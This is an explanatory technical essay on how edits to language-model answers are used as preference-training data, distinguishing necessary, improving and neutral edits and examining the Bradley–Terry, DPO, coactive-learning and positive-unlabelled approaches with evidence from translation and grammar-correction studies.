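# Telling corrections from alternative acceptable answers in preference feedback

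## What a correction is and how it reaches a reward model

Preference feedback is information about which of a language model's answers people like better. Developers use it to train the model further, usually through a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers. Much of this feedback comes from hired annotators who read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. More comes from people who edit an answer before they use it, such as an office worker who rewrites a drafted email, a programmer who alters suggested code, or a translator who revises a machine translation (which translators call post-editing). Developers often train on the original and edited versions as if the person had compared the two and chosen the edited one. But people edit texts for several reasons, and a log of the edit seldom includes the reason.

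Suppose a user asks an assistant for a one-line email to a colleague, and it drafts "Could you send the file by Friday?" The user changes this to "Please send the file by Friday." and sends it. The edit has at least three possible explanations. The user's firm may forbid staff to phrase a binding deadline as a question, because contractors have treated such questions as optional, and the user fixed a draft that broke this rule. Or there may be no rule, and the draft would have got the file, but the user knows that this colleague answers plain requests faster. Or the user may write "please send" out of habit, in which case the draft would have worked just as well, and on another day the user might have changed "Please send" to "Could you send".

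### Necessary, improving and neutral edits

An edit, in what follows, is any change a person makes to a model's answer, with no claim about why. An answer is acceptable if it meets the task's requirements, whether or not a better one exists. Write $y$ for the original answer, $y'$ for the edited one, $q$ for how good an answer is for this person and this task, and $m$ for the lowest quality that still meets the requirements. The three stories then come apart as follows:

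- a **necessary edit** turns an unacceptable answer into an acceptable one: $q(y) < m \le q(y')$;
- an **improving edit** changes an acceptable answer into one that the person, with reason, likes better: $m \le q(y) < q(y')$;
- a **neutral edit** replaces an acceptable answer with another equally good one: $m \le q(y) = q(y')$.

Some edits fail, for instance by introducing a typo, but the ambiguity exists even when everyone edits competently. Strictly, only a necessary edit is a correction. Many researchers use the word more loosely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) applies it to any improvement a person makes after the system has finished acting.

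Dividing edits only into those that were needed and those that were not hides the difference between improving and neutral edits. Translation researchers call both kinds "unnecessary" or "preferential", and many edits are one or the other. Only a neutral edit amounts to a tie, which is a judgement that neither of two answers is better. The user who knows how the colleague reads email has a real preference between two acceptable sentences. A developer who discards every unnecessary edit as a tie loses that preference, while one who treats every edit as a repair trains the model to score a good sentence as faulty. The definitions therefore rest on two separate comparisons, of the original answer with the requirements and of the original answer with the edited one, and the result of one does not determine the result of the other.

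Work on writing assistants supports at least part of this division. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues observe that users edit responses to personalise them as well as to make them more correct, and that edits are implicit feedback open to "diverse interpretations". In one of their examples, a user turns a summary into bullet points. The prose summary may have been accurate, but the user wanted another format. Their method assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit, though they allow in a footnote that some edits may be inconsistent with it.

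Gao and colleagues' experiments include an example closer to the neutral case. They used GPT-4 to play the user, gave it a preference such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and had it edit the assistant's drafts. When they asked GPT-4 directly for an edit, it always produced one, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. They therefore split the task into two steps, first checking whether the draft met the preference and then editing it only if it did not. A simulated user is poor evidence about people, but this result shows that asking for edits can be enough to produce them, even when the draft has no defect.

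### The record and its three uses

The usual record, $(x, y, y')$, consists of the prompt or context, the original answer and the edited answer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes it for an email assistant much like the one above. There, the context $x$ can include more than the typed request, such as the document on the screen and the user's calendar. If the user leaves the draft alone, the record still contains an "empty" edit, with $y' = y$. The record doesn't show whether an edit reflects a rule, a reason or a habit, unless the context happens to include that information.

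Misra and colleagues point out that one such record supports three methods of training that researchers had usually studied apart.

The simplest takes $y'$ as an example of a good answer and trains the model to produce it. The original answer plays no part.

The developer can instead rank $y'$ above $y$ and train on the ranking. Misra and colleagues argue that this is sometimes preferable because a user may only partly improve a draft. Training the model to copy $y'$ would then teach it an incomplete correction, whereas the ranking is accurate as long as $y'$ is better than $y$.

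The remaining use treats the size of the change as a penalty that training should reduce. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counting words and punctuation marks as units, the email takes three edits: replace "Could" with "Please", delete "you", and replace the question mark with a full stop. The distance is 3 whichever explanation of the edit is true. If the model had written the wrong day and the user had changed "Friday" to "Thursday", the distance would have been 1. A necessary edit can therefore score lower than a neutral one, because the distance is a better measure of how much the user typed than of how wrong the model was.

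All three uses assume, as Misra and colleagues state explicitly, that edits arise from deficiencies in the agent's response and that more editing means a more deficient response. The first part is true by definition for necessary edits. The assumption also covers improving edits if "deficient" means "less good than it could have been", but it is false for neutral edits. Their experiments cannot show how often it fails with human users, because language models again played the users, each with a list of preferences to enforce.

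Commercial training feeds edits to reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on a family of models from Meta, describes annotators who choose between two answers and then improve the chosen one, either by hand or by prompting the model to refine it. The reward model trains on the resulting ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. For the same project's data on tool use (such as calls to a search engine or a code interpreter), annotators stated a preference between two messages and edited one only if both had major problems, so an edit under that rule is meant to be necessary. Under the general rule, an edit might repair a bad answer that merely beat a worse one, or polish an answer that was already fine. The instructions to annotators therefore provide information about an edit that may be missing from the texts,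 and a dataset that keeps only the texts loses it.

### How a ranking becomes a score

To learn from rankings, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in a form equivalent to this:

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

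The left side is the probability that a person who sees the prompt $x$ prefers $y'$ to $y$. On the right, $r(x,y')$ and $r(x,y)$ are the scores of the two answers, and their difference is the reward gap. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, which means that about 73 of 100 people shown the same prompt and answers would be predicted to choose $y'$. A gap of 3 gives about 95%.

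Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each record with $y'$ as the winner, the developer computes a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the record badly, and adjusts the reward model to make it smaller:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 3. It shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training on any record pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, though more weakly as the gap grows. If the change from "Could you send" to "Please send" was neutral, the right gap is 0, but even at that gap this record still pushes the two sentences' scores apart.

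The formula also doesn't set a score at which answers become acceptable. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A necessary edit and an improving edit can therefore have the same score gap, and a reward model that fits both perfectly may still not have learned which original answer was unusable.

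A correction also doesn't show how much better the new answer is. Annotators who compare two answers can grade their preference, as Meta's did on a four-step scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Kaufmann and colleagues note that many interfaces also let people call two options equally good, and some versions of the Bradley–Terry formula reserve a probability for such ties. An edit includes no grade and no way to mark a tie. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, where people marked the passages they disliked and a model rewrote them one at a time, producing a chain of revisions. They couldn't estimate how much a revision raised the reward without asking further judges, and they doubted that every step raised it, since a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style. They call how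 to train on revisions in a principled way "an open question".

### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and change the language model directly. Supervised fine-tuning does this with $y'$ alone:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y'|} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $y'_i$ is the $i$-th token of the edited answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), $y'_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $|y'|$ is the number of tokens. The sum is large when the model gives the edited answer a low probability, and training raises that probability. The original sentence $y$ does not appear in the formula, so the loss does not penalise it directly. Its probability may still fall, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, and if "Please send" becomes more probable, some alternatives must become less probable.

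Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses both answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities and put it into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. Each fraction divides an answer's current probability by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability counts. The expression in the large brackets is again a reward gap, with the language model acting as its own reward model. The gap starts at 0 because the two models are identical. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Meta used for Llama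 3, a gap of 1 requires the odds of "Please send" against "Could you send" to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. The factor for a whole answer is the product of the factors for each token, so much smaller changes per token can produce it.

DPO controls only the gap between $y'$ and $y$, so the probability of $y'$ can fall during training as long as that of $y$ falls further. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this matters at Amazon, whose human post-edits were made on the output of older translation systems. The post-edit serves as the winner and the old system's raw output as the loser, but a newer model may already translate better than the post-edit on most counts. The post-edit can therefore be correctly ranked above the old output and still be a poor target. Developers sometimes combine DPO with a supervised loss, partly to keep the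 probability of the winning answers from falling. Meta did this by adding a supervised term on those answers to its DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2.

Three views of what an edit means underlie the choice of formula. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that post-edits can be reliable preferences "by construction", because the editor knows the new text should be better than the old, so $y'$ ranks above $y$. Other researchers treat the corrected version as a demonstration, which makes $y'$ one more acceptable answer and leaves $y$ unjudged. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a correction is a choice from a set of options, and what it reveals depends on what else the person could have done and why they chose as they did. These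 views differ on how often people edit answers that were already acceptable, whether the two texts alone show which kind of edit took place, and what a reward model learns when acceptable answers enter its data as losers. They also lead to different advice about training rules and what to ask the people who edit. Most of the direct evidence on whether edits were needed comes from translation, where a source text limits what counts as acceptable, so applying it to chat or coding assistants requires a further assumption.

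## The view that an edit ranks the new answer above the old one

An annotator who compares two finished answers may have no clear preference, since both may be fine or each may be better in some way. An editor, by contrast, writes the second answer to improve on the first. Berger and colleagues base their case for post-edits on this difference. They note that one translation can beat another on fluency, faithfulness, formality or terminology, so annotators struggle to choose between two plausible versions. To write a post-edit, the editor has to decide which of these qualities matter.

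They draw the two situations as diagrams, in which each arrow points from a cause to its result. In the notation used here, the diagrams are:

- **comparison:** $y' \rightarrow (y' \succ y) \leftarrow y$
- **post-editing:** $(y' \succ y) \rightarrow y' \leftarrow y$

In a comparison, an annotator judges two existing texts. An annotator who is torn may choose almost at random, and the dataset will look the same as if the preference were clear. In post-editing, the editor starts with one text and writes the second because they want something better. Nobody needs to ask afterwards which text the editor thinks is better, which is what Berger and colleagues mean by a preference "by construction".

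Berger and colleagues object to the common practice of publishing the post-edit, discarding the machine's version and training on the post-edit alone. They argue that this throws away a judgement about what was wrong with the machine's version, and in their experiments training on both texts gave better translations than supervised fine-tuning did. But an editor who merely improves a translation makes no such judgement, and Berger and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that the original translations were erroneous because they needed correction.

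Their data give some reason to think that editors don't make changes automatically. The training set has 9,290 English–Russian translations from Microsoft Office localisation, and editors left 5,263 of them untouched. Editors who leave more than half of the translations alone probably have a reason for the edits they make. The set also has 7,000 English–German translations from Wikipedia, and editors left only 448 of those untouched. The German translations may have been worse, or their editors may have been more willing to make changes.

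### How reliable the alternative is

Berger and colleagues also cite Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, as evidence that people are bad at comparing translations. In that study, 14 university students compared 400 pairs of machine translations from German into English, with "no preference" as an option. Another 16 students rated the same 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

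| Data used | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All raters, each rater's scores standardised | 0.28 | n/a |
| Only raters who agreed well with themselves | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Only translations with less disagreement | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Ratings are clearly more reliable than comparisons in only one row, where the researchers had removed the least consistent raters. Before this filtering, the two kinds of judgement were about equally reliable, and neither was good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) repeats the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 and also notes that they come after filtering. Ratings were easier to clean up, partly because a researcher can correct for a rater who scores everything low, while no such correction exists for comparisons.

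Another result from the same study supports Berger and colleagues more. The students who compared translations said the hard cases were pairs that were similar, or similarly bad. Kreutzer and colleagues chose pairs that differed as much as possible in their overlap with a reference translation, so the students' task was easier than comparing a text with a light revision of it. Post-edits are often light revisions. In Berger and colleagues' Russian test set, the two versions differ by about 17 edits per 100 words. Outside annotators would probably find many of those pairs hard to judge. That is a reason to rely on the editor, who knew what the change was for, but it could equally mean that many of the changes made little difference. The study doesn't show which reading is right, because it measured the reliability of ratings and comparisons and did not examine edits.

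### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) showed in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* that, under certain assumptions, a system can learn from an edited answer that is only slightly better than the original. In one of their examples, a web search user skips the first result and clicks the second and fourth, so the user would evidently have preferred a list with those two at the top. In another, the user of an online translator corrects part of a page. Neither the reordered list nor the partly corrected page is likely to be the best possible answer.

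In coactive learning, the system gives an answer $y_t$ in each round $t$, and the user returns an improved answer $y'_t$. Let $q$ again stand for how good an answer is for this user, and let $y^*_t$ be the best possible answer in that round. The feedback is **α-informative** if

$$q(y'_t) - q(y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(q(y^*_t) - q(y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The left side is the improvement that the user made, and the large brackets hold the improvement that was possible. Suppose a draft is worth 60 points and the best answer is worth 100. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the user must close a tenth of the distance, so the edited answer must be worth at least 64. The slack $\xi_t$, which is never negative, measures how far an edit falls short of that. A neutral edit leaves the draft at 60 and needs a slack of 4, while an edit that damages the draft and takes it down to 50 needs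 14. The system never sees any of these numbers. They serve only to state what one can prove about it.

Their basic algorithm assumes that quality is a weighted sum of an answer's features. For an email, these might be its length, its directness and whether it names a date. The user's weights, $w_*$, are unknown, so the system keeps its own and presents the answer that scores highest under them. After each edit, it adds the features of the edited answer, $y'_t$, to its weights and subtracts those of the original, $y_t$. If the user made the email shorter, the system's weight on length falls.

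The proof shows why the edited answer need not be the best one. Each update increases the overlap (the inner product) between the system's weights and the user's by exactly the quality that the edit gained. The system chose the answer that it scored highest, so no edit can score higher under its current weights, and this limits the length of its weights after $T$ rounds to a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. The overlap cannot exceed the product of the two sets of weights' lengths, so the total quality gained from edits over $T$ rounds is also at most a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, and the average gain per round shrinks towards zero. If every edit closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in quality between the system's answer and the best one, that gap must also shrink on average.

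Shivaswamy and Joachims call the average distance the regret, and their result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(q(y^*_t)-q(y_t)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length that an answer's list of features can have, and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the length of the user's weights. In words, the system's answers fall short of the best ones, on average, by no more than the average slack divided by $\alpha$, plus a term that halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. With perfect feedback the slack is zero and the regret disappears in the long run. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average slack of half a point, the guarantee never gets better than 5 points. For this kind of quality function no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, although Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive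 Learning*, obtained a faster one for a narrower class of loss functions.

Like the Bradley–Terry formula, the inequality has no minimum standard, so an edit that raises an answer's score from 60 to 64 counts the same whether or not the draft was already acceptable. Coactive learning requires only that edits tend to improve the answer.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this requirement on search users. Sixteen students answered ten questions with Google, and the researchers revised each list of results by moving everything the student had clicked to the top. Five assessors then judged how relevant the results were. The revised list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining 30% were unchanged. Among the lists that did change, roughly 82% got better, 14% got worse and 5% stayed equally good. The pattern held when the researchers secretly reversed Google's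 first ten results for some students. These results are encouraging, but a searcher who clicks on a link is looking for something specific, while someone who rewords a sentence may not be.

The evidence from translation is more mixed. In *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015) simulated a user who picks a better translation from a list of up to 1,000 candidates, where "better" meant a higher score under a formula they had tuned towards human post-edits. Regret fell towards a minimum whether the simulated user closed at least a tenth of the distance to the best answer or all of it, and they suggested that "light" post-edits might be preferable to full ones. They also compared the chosen translations with human post-edits. In the 5,725 cases where the choice met the α-informative condition without slack, it was closer to the human post-edit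 than the original was in 52% and further away in 24%. So a choice that is guaranteed to improve on one measure often fails to improve on a closely related one.

### Edits as rankings in language-model training

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. The model drafts a text, the user edits it, and DPO trains the model to favour the edited version over the draft. They argue that such a pair can be much more informative than two drafts from the same model, because the user can supply text that the model might take a long time to find by sampling. On three benchmarks, covering film reviews, summaries and assistant dialogue, their method learned faster than conventional training on comparisons. But their theory is weaker than the one for weighted sums. They keep the slack term but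 replace the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term with the accumulated error of whatever method learns the preferences, and they do not expect a comparable formula for deep networks.

Meta relied on the same assumption when it ranked edited answers first in the Llama 3 data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* presents the editing step as a way "to encourage annotators to further improve the preferred response". For training, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had graded the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better" than the rejected one, and it discarded samples with similar responses. Annotators gave that grade before they edited the answer, so it does not cover the edit. Even a trivial edit therefore puts the new answer first, unless the filter for similar responses removes the pair.

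The argument that an edit is better by construction is also weaker for some of Meta's edits than for Berger and colleagues' post-edits. When a Llama 3 annotator asked the model to refine its own answer, the model wrote the new text, so the ranking is only as reliable as the annotator's check of the result.

Misra and colleagues, several of whom work at the software company Databricks, argue that ordinary users have a stake in the answers they edit because they need the email or the code themselves. Annotators paid to compare answers have no such stake, and developers usually have to check their labels. On this argument, edits that people make unprompted in a product should be better evidence of a preference than edits that a developer requests.

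### Where intention and result come apart

An edit makes it certain only that the editor wanted something better than $y$, not that $y'$ is better. Editors sometimes introduce mistakes, and even a version without new mistakes may be no improvement. An annotator comparing two answers may judge carelessly, but at least judges the text that goes into the training data.

There is evidence that professional post-edits improve machine translations on average. Berger and colleagues scored the machine translations and post-edits in their test data with XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. The German post-edits averaged 97.0 against 94.5 for the machine translations, and the Russian ones 93.8 against 91.4. These averages support the ranking for the collection as a whole, but they do not show how many individual edits were improvements. A minority of large repairs among many neutral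 changes could produce the same averages.

A more basic problem is that the editor may never have wanted a better answer. In Berger and colleagues' second diagram, the preference is the first cause. When an annotator's job is to edit, the first cause can be the instruction instead. The annotator reads a good answer, has no complaint, and changes a few words because the task asks for a change. The simulated user that edited drafts which already met its preferences is an extreme example. Meta created the same pressure when it encouraged annotators to "further improve" the answer they had just picked as the better of two. Its stricter rule for tool use, which reserved edits for major problems, created much less. The argument from construction is therefore strongest when people are free to leave an answer alone and have their own reason to change it.

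### The reply that edits need to be right only on average

Defenders of this view can accept all of these objections, because they don't need every edit to be an improvement. Tucker and colleagues assume only that users improve the text "on average", and they use the slack to account for edits that make it worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims had already proved a version of their result that replaces the actual improvement with the expected improvement over the edits a user might make to a given answer. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends that version to people who correct a robot's movements. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) adds the condition that the user must not be too noisy.

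For the average version, suppose each of a user's edits has a 50% chance of being neutral, and the other edits close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the best answer. The expected improvement is then at least $\alpha/2$ of that distance, with no slack. Putting $\alpha/2$ into the bound doubles the remaining term, so the system needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If neutral edits really are random, they slow learning down but don't prevent it or send it in the wrong direction.

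Misra and colleagues make a similar assumption about users explicit, and derive the Bradley–Terry model from it:

$$\frac{P_{\text{edit}}(y \to y' \mid x)}{P_{\text{edit}}(y' \to y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

The left side compares how often the user would turn $y$ into $y'$ with how often they would turn $y'$ into $y$. On the right, $\pi_*$ is the ideal model for this user. If the ideal model would write "Could you send the file by Friday?" and "Please send the file by Friday." equally often, the user must be equally likely to change either one into the other.

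Someone who writes "please send" out of habit doesn't behave like that. They always change the question into the request and never the reverse, so the equation implies that the request is better. Repetition makes this worse, because each edit counts as more evidence for the same sentence. The averaging in coactive learning doesn't remove the problem either. It covers only the possible edits to one particular answer, so useful edits to other emails can't make up for a fixed habit with this one. The reply therefore depends on whether people's unnecessary edits are scattered or consistent, which the theory doesn't specify.

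Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the answers the system gives are still good. If two sentences are equally good, a system that always chooses "Please send" has no regret, however strongly it prefers that sentence. Tucker and colleagues note that their own measure of error likewise stays low when a model wrongly ranks two answers of similar value. This is reasonable for a writing assistant that has to produce one good email, but less reassuring for a reward model, whose scores developers also use to decide how bad the other answers are.

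## The view that an edit only supplies another acceptable answer

On a more cautious reading, the email edit shows only that the user found "Please send the file by Friday." acceptable, since they sent it. It doesn't show that "Could you send the file by Friday?" was unacceptable, or even worse. On this view, the record $(x, y, y')$ holds one good answer, $y'$, and one that nobody has judged, $y$. Supervised fine-tuning suits this reading because its loss contains only $y'$. The reading is most plausible for tasks with many right answers, where writing one doesn't mean rejecting the others.

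### The original answer as an unlabelled example

Machine-learning researchers call learning from this kind of data positive-unlabelled learning, or PU learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of online advertising. A click shows that a user found an advert interesting, but some adverts the user didn't click may also have interested them. An unlabelled item is therefore either a negative or a positive that nobody labelled. According to Bekker and Davis, the simplest and "most naive" assumption is that all unlabelled items are negative.

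How wrong that assumption is depends on how many items are positive and how many of the positives are labeled. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this for hospital reports, which often leave out findings that were not the reason for the scan. Radiologists who re-examined the images found 32 with an enlarged heart, 14 of which had original reports that omitted it. Those 14 were only 7% of the 195 reports that did not mention the condition. A missing mention therefore usually meant that the heart was not enlarged, even though the reports omitted almost half of the enlarged hearts.

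The same arithmetic applies to edits. Assume that people leave a draft alone only if it is acceptable, so that every untouched draft counts as a labelled positive and every edited draft is unlabelled. Let $a$ be the share of all drafts that are acceptable, and $\ell$ the share that people leave alone. Then

$$P(y \text{ acceptable} \mid y \text{ edited}) = \frac{a - \ell}{1 - \ell}$$

The numerator is the share of drafts that were acceptable but that someone edited anyway. In Berger and colleagues' data, editors left about 57% of the Russian translations untouched but only 6% of the German ones. If 80% of the translations in both sets were acceptable, then 54% of the edited Russian translations were acceptable, and 79% of the edited German ones. An edit would then be real evidence that a Russian translation was unacceptable, but almost no evidence that a German one was. If only 60% of the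 Russian translations were acceptable, the figure for the edited ones drops to 8%. The result depends heavily on $a$, but only $\ell$ can be calculated from the log.

PU methods also need an assumption about which positives get a label. The most common one is that every positive has the same chance, $c$, of getting one. Bekker and Davis explain that an item's probability of being labelled is then $c$ times its probability of being positive. If $c$ is one half, a classifier that treats every unlabelled item as negative will give an answer that is certainly acceptable a probability of 50% instead of 100%. All its probabilities are too low by the same factor, so it still ranks the items correctly, and dividing the probabilities by $c$ corrects them.

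A user who always turns "Could you send" into "Please send" breaks this assumption, because only the request ever gets a label. Bekker and Davis also cover the case where the chance of a label depends on the item. A learner can correct for this if the labelling process is known, but otherwise needs further assumptions.

Kobayashi and colleagues built the correction into DPO. For each medical finding, they edit a model's report to make one version that mentions the finding and one that omits it. Ordinary preference training would rank the omission first whenever the hospital's report lacked a mention. Their loss is instead

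$$R = a\,R^{+}_{\text{pos}} - a\,R^{-}_{\text{pos}} + R^{-}_{\text{all}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of images that actually show the finding. $R^{+}$ is the average loss for ranking the mention first, and $R^{-}$ is the average loss for ranking the omission first. The subscripts indicate whether the average is over images known to show the finding or over all images. The last term wrongly rewards omission on images that show the finding, and the middle term subtracts exactly that part. If $a$ is correct and omissions are random within each type of finding, the result equals, on average, the loss that complete labels would give. In the paper's experiments, the method detected more findings than standard training and recovered more of those that the reports had left out.

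The experiments show that the correction can work in preference training, but they don't test it on human edits, because nobody edited these reports to improve them. To use it on edits, a developer would need an estimate of $a$, for instance from people who judge a sample of drafts without editing them. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies the PU idea to a language model's own answers. It treats one answer from a stronger model as a good example and the smaller model's answers as unlabelled, because some of them may also be correct.

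### Tasks with many right answers

A sentence can have more than one acceptable grammar correction. In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten people correct the same 50 essays by non-native speakers of English. The ten people produced nine different versions of the sentence "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." Two wrote that social media "plays a vital role". Other versions included "plays an important role", "plays a vitally important role" and "is playing a vital important role", and one person left the sentence unchanged.

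Bryant and Ng then scored each annotator against the others with $F_{0.5}$, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of a person's edits that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's edits that the person made, giving more weight to the first. The same corrections scored an average of 46 against one other annotator and 73 against nine. An annotator scored against a single reference lost many points for edits that another annotator had also made. Annotators agreed much more on whether a noun should be plural than on word choice, where more alternatives exist. They also differed in how much they edited, making between 2,391 and 5,560 changes to the same essays.

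Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, tested whether disagreement could also come from bad correctors. They collected many corrections of 52 sentences of at most 15 words from crowd workers told to correct only where necessary and not for style. From these, they estimated that sentences had an average of 1,351 corrections each, including ones they had not seen. Only one or two per sentence had a frequency of 10% or more. Other workers judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time, so some of the variation was error, but most of it was not. Choshen and Abend estimated that a perfect corrector who chose among valid corrections as people do would exactly match one of 20 references only about half the time.

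Choshen and Abend also worked out what happens to a system that gets no credit for valid answers outside the references. Suppose it is 80% sure that a phrase contains an error, has a 60% chance of finding a valid correction, and the references cover 30% of the valid corrections. If it leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit 20% of the time. If it corrects the phrase, it gets credit $0.6 \times 0.3$, or 18%, of the time. Training or tuning against such references favours doing nothing, and the systems they examined often made about a tenth as many corrections as people did.

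This evidence shows that $y'$ is rarely the only good answer, but not that $y$ is also good, since a learner's sentence often does contain an error. Machine translation allows a closer test because several people can edit the same output. In *This translation is not too bad*, Koponen (2013) gave 11 native speakers of Finnish 139 short English texts, each with three machine translations. They picked the best translation of each text and edited it if necessary. All 11 picked the same translation for 78 texts. Nobody edited it for 44 of these texts, and at least one person edited it for the other 34. For 33 of those 34, someone else accepted it unchanged.

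So an edit by one person seldom meant that everyone found the translation unacceptable. Some editors who accepted a translation may have overlooked a fault, but Koponen also saw people change correct translations to include an expression they preferred. In one case, eight of eleven editors picked a correct translation of a question about visiting a museum, and two of the eight edited it anyway. The other three editors started from a translation that had several errors and used a different Finnish verb for "want".

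The editors' final versions varied as well. Of the 139 texts, 80 were edited by at least one person, and all 11 editors ended with the same wording for only 4 of those 80. For 21, they produced four or more versions. "This apple is not too bad" led to ten versions from 11 people, one of which means roughly "This apple is quite good". Koponen thinks the simple sentences and the good machine translations probably kept the number of versions down. Longer or harder texts might therefore produce more versions, and so might chat, where no source text limits the answer's content.

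### Disagreement between annotators

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use the term human label variation for legitimate disagreement between annotators, as opposed to mistakes such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. In one example, the prompt was a request for five blue cocktail recipes. One annotator preferred an answer that went straight to the recipes, and another preferred one that opened with a friendly introduction.

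A dataset that records only the majority's choice makes this difference of taste look like a difference in quality. Edit logs have the same problem from the start, because usually only one person edits each draft. If the first annotator had been the user and had deleted the introduction, the log would record the version without it as the preferred answer, with no sign that another user would have kept it.

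This is a good reason not to treat $y$ as bad for everyone, but a weaker reason to ignore $y$ altogether. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish each annotator's judgements and to collect several kinds of feedback, including corrections, because developers can learn about people from the differences. A developer who keeps only $y'$ avoids making a false claim about all users but loses the evidence that this user dislikes introductions.

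### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) makes the opposite choice and always treats the model's own answer as the loser. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues start from a dataset of prompts with good answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and training ranks the dataset's answer above the model's without anyone comparing the two. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes this as DPO with the dataset answer as winner and the previous round's answer as loser.

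The rule is often right at first. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model gave exact percentages that it had probably made up, while the dataset answer named buses as the usual choice, with a caveat about having no current data. After one round of training, the model gave the same caveat, named public transport and added some detail, but SPIN would still treat an answer like that as the loser in the next round.

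The email example shows the effect of the rule when both answers are good. Suppose people write "Please send" and "Could you send" equally often, but the model writes "Could you send" 80% of the time. If each pair combines one human and one model sentence, "Please send" wins in 40% of pairs, "Could you send" wins in 10%, and the two sentences are identical in the rest. Training then makes "Could you send" less probable only because the model uses it more often than people do. Once the model also writes each sentence half the time, each wins in 25% of pairs and the effects cancel out.

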